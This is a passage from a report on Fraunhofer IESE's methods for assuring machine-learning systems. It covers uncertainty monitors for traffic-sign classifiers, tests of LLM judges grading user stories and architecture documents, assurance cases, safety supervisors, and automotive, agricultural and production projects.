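Neither SafeML nor SCUE can show that a particular output is correct. A classifier that misclassifies 8% of ordinary images also misclassifies 8% of a batch that matches the design data. If the monitor compares features one at a time, it can also miss a new combination of familiar values. When a country introduces a new sign, the sign may appear in one batch out of hundreds and hardly change the distance, although the classifier is wrong every time. The distance can also be large when the model classifies an unusual scene correctly. A large distance is a reason for caution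 about a whole stretch of driving, but the system still needs another estimate for the individual image.

### Explaining what a model relies on

Explanation methods show which parts of an input influenced an output. If a heat map shows that a classifier recognises stop signs by the trees behind them, developers can add training images with other backgrounds. In 2021, Naveed Akram, Pascal Gerber and Daniel Schneider used explanation methods to harden a CNN-LSTM, a neural network that detects local patterns and remembers earlier parts of a sequence.

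IESE has published much less on explaining models than on uncertainty. Its blog page *Dependable AI / Verlässliche KI* lists ten posts on topics such as fault injection, standards and software agents, none of them mainly about explanation. The institute's most detailed recent evidence on how people react to explanations comes from a study of a language model that grades requirements.

### Checking a language model that grades software documents

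A second language model can judge whether open-ended output is good faster than a person can, but it can also be wrong. *DeepQuali* (Trendowicz, Seifert and colleagues, 2026) tested such a "judge" on user stories, which are short descriptions of what a user wants from a piece of software. Three of the five researchers work at IESE, including Jedlitschka, the head of Data Science.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each story from 1 to 4 on six common criteria, such as whether the story is small enough and whether developers can test the result. It also explained each rating, listed problems and judged whether the story was ready to implement. Four engineers from two small companies rated five stories from their own company on the same scale, which had no neutral middle option.

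The engineers often disagreed with each other. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two people rank everything in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated, was 0.36 at one company and 0.46 at the other. Without ties, a value of 0.36 means that the two engineers put 68% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The model's agreement with the engineers was also modest. The published match rates add up to 57 identical ratings out of 140, or 41%, compared with 25% for random guessing. For testability, three of the four engineers never gave a story the same rating as the model, which was usually more generous than the engineers. The model was stricter about size, and Trendowicz and colleagues suspect that detailed lists of steps or acceptance criteria misled it into recommending that teams split their stories.

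The abstract nevertheless reports that the experts "largely agreed" with the assessments. This refers mostly to the overall ratings and explanations, which the engineers discussed in workshops after giving their own ratings. Engineers at the second company gave the model's assessments clearly better marks than those at the first, although the exact match rates were similar, at 43% and 39%. This proves little, because only four people took part and the first company had time for only three stories in its workshop. Still, it is a reason not to treat satisfaction with an explanation as evidence that the rating is right. The engineers did notice that the model seemed to search for problems where there were none, and that it sometimes gave less than the top readiness rating without having found any problem.

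Fraunhofer IESE's *Improving User Story Quality Using LLMs* (2026) advises teams to use the LLM's output as a checklist and leave the decision to people. That seems right, because the tool's human graders cannot agree on the correct answer.

A judge model needs to be tested for more than agreement with people. *VeeReview* (2026), an independent study of software written by AI agents, also calls for tests of repeatability and of construct validity, meaning whether the score measures the intended quality. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of judge models in software engineering, found that accuracy measured with one prompt and one order of answers is rarely stable. It recommends checking whether a change of format alters the verdict, and using stronger evidence to decide unstable cases. Trendowicz and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero because higher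 settings gave inconsistent ratings. This makes repeated answers more alike, but it does not show whether a reworded prompt would produce the same grade.

Another IESE department, which specialises in software architecture, did measure repeatability. In *Using LLMs to Evaluate Architecture Documents*, Elberzhager, Gerbershagen and Ginkel (2026) used their tool Quasar to rate the documentation of two software projects three times each. Quasar used the openly available models Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 to score 25 statements from 0 to 4, and two software architects scored the same statements on the same scale. For a project with 266 documentation files, the three runs were largely consistent and differed from the architects' average by 27%. For a project with only 11 text files, the runs were inconsistent and differed from the architects' average by 43%, and Quasar gave no result for three statements.

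If these percentages refer to the full scale, 43% is no better than guessing, since two numbers picked at random from 0 to 4 differ by 1.6 points on average, or 40% of the scale. Quasar also saved little time. It took 68 minutes on the larger project, compared with 60 for the human review. All the models in the two IESE studies date from 2024, and much stronger ones are now available, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

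Elberzhager and colleagues limited the use of language models in Deutschland.Digital, a marketplace where German municipalities choose from more than 100 software products. An early prototype used language models for almost every criterion, but the results were hard to reproduce. The service now checks most criteria with deterministic code and uses a language model only for a few questions that are hard to program, such as whether people are rude to each other in a project's issue tracker.

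## Assurance services and projects in automotive, agriculture and production

A carmaker still has to show that the whole car is acceptably safe after it has checked its data, wrapped its classifier and installed a monitor. IESE organizes this work in a "W-model", a chart of the activities in an AI system's life cycle and the people responsible for them, from managers to engineers. The model builds on VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a German application rule for developing trustworthy autonomous systems.

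### From the business idea to operation

Fraunhofer IESE starts with a potential analysis. For a car that reads stop signs, this would cover whether the function is worth its cost, which standards apply and whether enough data can be obtained. A prototype can help answer these questions. Engineers then turn the business goal into technical requirements, analyse what could happen if the car misses a sign, and divide the system into hardware, conventional software and AI components.

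Data scientists improve the AI component until it meets its quality criteria. Engineers then integrate it with the other parts, test the complete vehicle and release the vehicle only if it meets the acceptance criteria. During operation, they monitor the system and use what they find to improve it. A model that continues to learn in use needs additional safeguards, because nobody knows at design time which data it will learn from.

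The departments divide the work roughly by field. Data Science contributes data checks, model tests and uncertainty estimates, while Safety Engineering provides the hazard analysis, the safety argument for the whole vehicle and methods for managing risk on the road. Their work overlaps, though. Jan Reich, the head of Safety Engineering, co-wrote several of the papers on handling uncertainty.

### The assurance case

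Under functional safety standards such as IEC 61508, an engineer rates the risk of a failure, derives a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, and selects the measures that a table lists for that level. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) argue that this approach hardly works for machine learning. At level 4, a safety function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but models for common classification tasks are wrong between once in ten and once in a thousand cases, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. The standards also don't quantify how effective a software measure has to be, so nobody can check whether a new measure for neural networks is equally effective.

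Adler and Klaes, both at IESE, propose an assurance case instead. The manufacturer states a top-level claim, such as "the vehicle is acceptably safe on German roads", and breaks it down into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. It must also state its assumptions. For example, if an infrared camera detects workers by their body heat, the manufacturer assumes that their clothes do not hide it. An auditor can question that assumption, and the factory can restrict what people wear.

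For a data-driven component, the manufacturer first has to show that conventional software could hardly do the job and that the rest of the system limits the harm from a wrong output. The argument about the model then has one branch showing that developers have reduced its failures as far as reasonably practicable and another showing that the remaining failure probability meets a numerical target. Without the first branch, a developer with a lenient target could leave out improvements that take little effort.

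Adler and Klaes suggest attaching measurable indicators to claims and assumptions so that the carmaker can keep checking the assurance argument after the sale. If it has assumed that 5% of signs are faded, it can check that figure against data from its fleet. A supplier can also deliver its component with a machine-readable assurance case, which IESE calls a Digital Dependability Identity. The carmaker can then compare the supplier's conditions with those in its own vehicle.

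Data scientists seldom know the software that safety engineers use for assurance cases. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents pyAC, a framework for Jupyter notebooks, which combine text, runnable code and results in one document. In their example, a notebook searches traffic-sign images for labels that are probably wrong, and a person checks and corrects them. The notebook records the versions of the data and the model so that an assessor can repeat the analysis. The co-authors come from IESE, the machine manufacturer TRUMPF, the company NovelSense and the University of York. They demonstrate the framework but do not test whether it saves work or leads to better arguments.

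### One claim about a stop sign

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022), Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues use invented numbers to show how evidence can support the second branch. In their example, a car has to stop at every junction with a stop sign. The developers want to show with 99.99% confidence that the classifier overlooks fewer than 0.2% of stop signs without giving a warning. If they test it on 100,000 representative images of stop signs, it has to miss fewer than 149. This limit is stricter than 0.2% of the images, which would be 200, to allow for a lucky sample.

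This test covers only correctly labelled images from within the application scope. Let q be the upper bound on the miss rate in the test and s the probability that the car is outside the scope, where the calculation again assumes that the classifier is always wrong. Let d be the share of misses that the car detects while driving, and r the share of out-of-scope situations that it detects. The probability of a miss without a warning is then at most

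q(1 − s)(1 − d) + s(1 − r)

The result must not exceed 0.002. Each additional factor changes the highest value of q that the developers can accept:

| Factor added | Value in the example | Highest acceptable q |
|---|---|---|
| Test alone | none | 0.0020 |
| Use outside the scope | s = 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| Detection of misses | d = 0.30 | 0.0021 |
| Detection of use outside the scope | r = 0.495 | 0.0025 |
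| Wrong labels in the test data | up to 0.1% of images | 0.0015 |

The value of s comes from fleet data and expert judgement about trips abroad and new sign designs. The runtime check catches 85 of about 200 misses (42.5%), which supports a lower bound of 30% for d. For r, half of the out-of-scope cases are trips abroad, and GPS detects 99% of those. In the last step, Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a miss. The final limit of 0.0015 corresponds to about 105 misses in the 100,000 images.

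The last step is less cautious than it looks because it assumes that the runtime check catches the misses hidden by wrong labels as well as it catches other misses, which nobody has measured. If the check caught none of the hidden misses, the highest acceptable q would fall to about 0.0011. Kläs and colleagues are more careful about SafeML and similar monitors. They recommend using them but consider it questionable to count their effect in r, because no representative sample of out-of-scope cases exists.

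On the road, if the classifier outputs "no stop sign" and the Uncertainty Wrapper's bound is above a set threshold, the component marks the output as doubtful, and the car slows down or prompts the driver to take over. If there was a stop sign, the miss then no longer counts against the target. However, the calculation doesn't limit false alarms, so a component that marked every output as doubtful would have a perfect d of 1 but make the car useless. Developers therefore need a second target for how often the car may slow down unnecessarily.

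### Supervisors and dynamic risk management

The part of the system that overrides the AI is called a safety supervisor. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022), which has a co-author from Bosch, compares ways to build one. A simple supervisor replaces an estimate with the worst case whenever the estimate's uncertainty exceeds a limit. A "safety margin selector" receives the uncertainty for every possible value and picks a value that is cautious enough. Both can adapt the limit to the situation, for instance by accepting more uncertainty while a driver is watching.

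The researchers simulated two vehicles driving in a platoon at 60 to 80 km/h. The more grip the leading vehicle has, the harder it can brake and the larger the gap behind it has to be. Without an estimate of the grip, the follower has to use a friction coefficient of 1.1, although wet asphalt reaches only about 0.64. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the required gap averaged 14.7 metres in this worst case, 12.6 metres with the simple supervisor and 10.6 metres with the margin selector. Adapting the limit as well reduced it to 10.4 metres, 29% below the worst case. At a human-like reaction time of 0.8 seconds, the same reduction of 4.3 metres was only 13% of the worst-case gap.

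An adaptive limit saved only about 0.3 metres in the figures from Groß and colleagues, although they stress the value of taking the driving situation into account. Most of the gain came from using the full range of possible values. For the simulation, they also assumed that the estimation errors follow a known bell curve, and they allowed an uncertainty of only one in a million when no driver was watching. A wrapper that counts errors would need about 9.2 million error-free cases in a single leaf to justify that level of uncertainty at 99.99% confidence. The distances therefore show what a very well understood estimator could achieve. Outside IESE, *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) discusses the same patterns for aircraft.

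Dynamic risk management extends the idea from one value to the whole driving situation. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes a cycle in which the system repeatedly monitors its surroundings, assesses its own capabilities and the current risk, and adjusts its behaviour. If the wrapper reports high uncertainty in fog, the car rates its camera as less capable and increases its distance from the vehicle ahead. The risk assessment considers the consequences of an error, because overlooking a sign at walking pace on an empty road is less dangerous than at a busy junction. IESE's SINADRA framework estimates this risk from factors such as road layout, light, weather and the behaviour of other road users. It uses a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on each other.

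Schneider and colleagues call the approach "a vision and a framework" and name several open problems. The uncertainty of a single output is often so high that the car would react too often, so they recommend combining estimates over time. They also see no way yet to obtain strong evidence that a learned component will always work as intended. They therefore argue that safety should depend on other channels that engineers can verify more easily. Kläs and colleagues are less optimistic about this solution, because it is often hardly possible to remove the learned component from the safety-critical path. For example, a map can provide a second source of information about stop signs, but the car may have only its camera to detect a sign that was put up yesterday.

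### Standards, courses and the AI Act

VDE-AR-E 2842-61 makes assurance cases a key concept and extends them beyond safety to other aspects of trustworthiness. DIN SPEC 92005 covers uncertainty estimates, which can serve as evidence in assurance cases. Kläs, who was the deputy chairman, recommends the free document in a post for Fraunhofer IESE, though he says he is "somewhat biased".

The institute also sells training. A basic course for certified data scientists, run with Fraunhofer's Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Alliance, teaches general data science. An advanced certificate covers the safety assurance of AI, and managers can book introductory talks.

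The EU's AI Act gives companies a legal reason to collect such evidence, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. However, Article 2 of the Act leaves cars and tractors largely to the EU's vehicle-approval rules.

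The delay probably makes assurance services less urgent for some companies, but those that need several years to develop a product still have to plan their tests and records now. It is less certain that they will choose IESE's approach. Adler and Klaes noted in 2022 that the draft Act did not mention assurance cases, and that an international technical report on AI and functional safety was moving towards fixed rules.

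### Automotive projects

The transfer project with IAV is the clearest case of a Data Science method reaching a company. IAV uses machine learning for control tasks that engineers cannot fully specify in advance. Fraunhofer IESE applied the wrapper to one of IAV's components and trained the company's staff in a series of workshops with practical exercises. The aim was to find uncertain situations during development and to rely less on worst-case assumptions in operation. IESE reports that it transferred the know-how successfully, but gives no project dates or measured effects, such as fewer errors or higher availability.

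PRO-OPT explored models of digital collaboration, focusing on data quality and on controlling how others use shared data. IESE's short description of the project does not mention the safety of an AI system.

Safety Engineering works on the vehicle as a whole. In a research cooperation, IESE and Hitachi investigated what future safety engineering for autonomous driving needs to cover. IESE describes the project in one sentence, without dates or findings.

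The VVM project, also called V&V Methods, focused on driving in cities. Reich presented its framework for the safety argument at the project's final event in Stuttgart in 2023. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on structuring safety arguments for automated vehicles, cites the presentation along with frameworks from the self-driving companies Waymo and Aurora. According to Adler and Klaes, VVM left the detailed examination of the argument for data-driven models to another German project, KI-Absicherung.

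Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes a successor to KI-Absicherung that has 24 partners and a budget of €34.5 million and runs from March 2025 to February 2028. The partners are developing a safety argument for an AI function that detects pedestrians, and they test it in three increasingly complex use cases. IKS co-leads the work on the formal basis of the argument. The partner list in *Safe AI Engineering* from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) includes IESE but does not describe IESE's contribution.

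AI4SDV is about using AI to write vehicle software, whether or not that software contains AI. IESE announced its role in October 2026 through the science news service idw. The announcement, *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026), lists ambitious goals: in the long term, AI should support up to 80% of engineering tasks, and the first complete versions of a function should contain over 30% fewer errors. IESE's Safety Engineering department is studying how AI can extract safety knowledge from standards, trace the effects of a change and link safety arguments across documents, and how engineers can check and correct the results. Reich is concerned that faster programming achieves little if the safety case is ready only months later.

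*AI4SDV* is an account of the project by the High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart (HLRS), one of its partners. The project runs from September 2026 to October 2029 with funding from the EU's Chips Joint Undertaking, and its more than 50 partners include Mercedes-Benz Tech Innovation, Infineon and IAV. It is only three months old, so its goals have yet to be met.

Another new project, Mod2SDV, deals with software updates. idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Accelerates Safe and Secure Software Updates for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026) describes software intended to identify which safety evidence remains valid after a change and which tests engineers have to repeat. If an update replaced the sign classifier, for example, engineers would have to repeat its 100,000-image test, but evidence about the brakes might still be valid. Safety Engineering provides the analysis, and IESE's Virtual Engineering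 department connects real vehicle parts with simulated ones for the tests.

### Agriculture

DEMETER, a project in the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme, aims to make farming more efficient and sustainable by helping farmers base decisions on data. Fraunhofer IESE's *Data-driven business model with Data & Analytics* lists it among the institute's data science references. The project uses ordinary data analytics to advise farmers, who make the decisions themselves.

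Schneider and colleagues use a tractor and a round baler to illustrate a safety problem with machines that control each other. The baler can steer the tractor and set its speed, although the two may come from different manufacturers. The baler's manufacturer knows how to send the commands but not how reliably an unknown tractor will carry them out, and an unwanted acceleration could injure somebody.

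IESE addresses this with a conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, which it has studied and applied for more than ten years. The baler's manufacturer takes responsibility for the whole combination. It deals with causes of danger inside the baler in the usual way and turns those outside into conditions that the tractor and any added sensors must meet. Experts check the certificate in advance. When a farmer connects the machines, the tractor and sensors report what they can guarantee, and from this the baler derives its own guarantee and, for example, a maximum speed.

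The certificates use yes-or-no logic, so an uncertainty of 1.7% from a wrapper would first have to become a condition such as "below 2%". Schneider and colleagues name calculating with probabilities as a possible extension. The baler is an example in a paper, and they report no field trial of it.

### Production

Gebr. Pfeiffer supplies plants that process cement, coal, lime, gypsum and ceramics. Fraunhofer IESE's *Innovative data-based services* describes how the institute developed and evaluated algorithms that analyse measurements from different types of mill over time. Some follow rules from experts, while others use AI to detect unusual patterns. The results went into GPpro, a service that plant operators can use to protect their mills and plan maintenance. IESE publishes no figures on prevented breakdowns or false alarms. The project used AI to monitor machines and did not aim to prove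 that the AI itself is safe. SATURN, a medical portal, suggests traceable tentative diagnoses to doctors whose patients have an unclear illness, and IESE's short description of it is not about proving the AI safe either.

ExamAI addressed the safety of AI in industrial production and human resources. Factory robots often stop completely when a person crosses a light barrier. A smarter function could slow the robot only when somebody comes close, but it would have to recognise people and anticipate their movements. *AI at work* (2021) explains that the EU's draft machinery rules would have required an independent body, rather than the manufacturer, to test AI components with such safety functions.

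Adler and Klaes discussed assurance cases for these machines at an ExamAI workshop with industry, accident insurers and standards experts. The participants had serious objections. They said that two auditors may judge the same argument differently, with no accepted criteria to settle the matter, and that suppliers may not want to reveal how their components work. They also said that a checklist can be faster and cheaper than an assurance case, and that very few people know both safety and data science deeply.

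In response, the project recommended that policymakers create spaces for trying out the method, support organisations that help to write standards, and bring the safety and AI communities closer together. According to Adler and Klaes, the car industry already used assurance cases heavily in 2022, but manufacturing and agriculture had almost completely neglected them in practice. They suggest that machines in those sectors were generally simpler and less dangerous, and needed AI less for safety functions.
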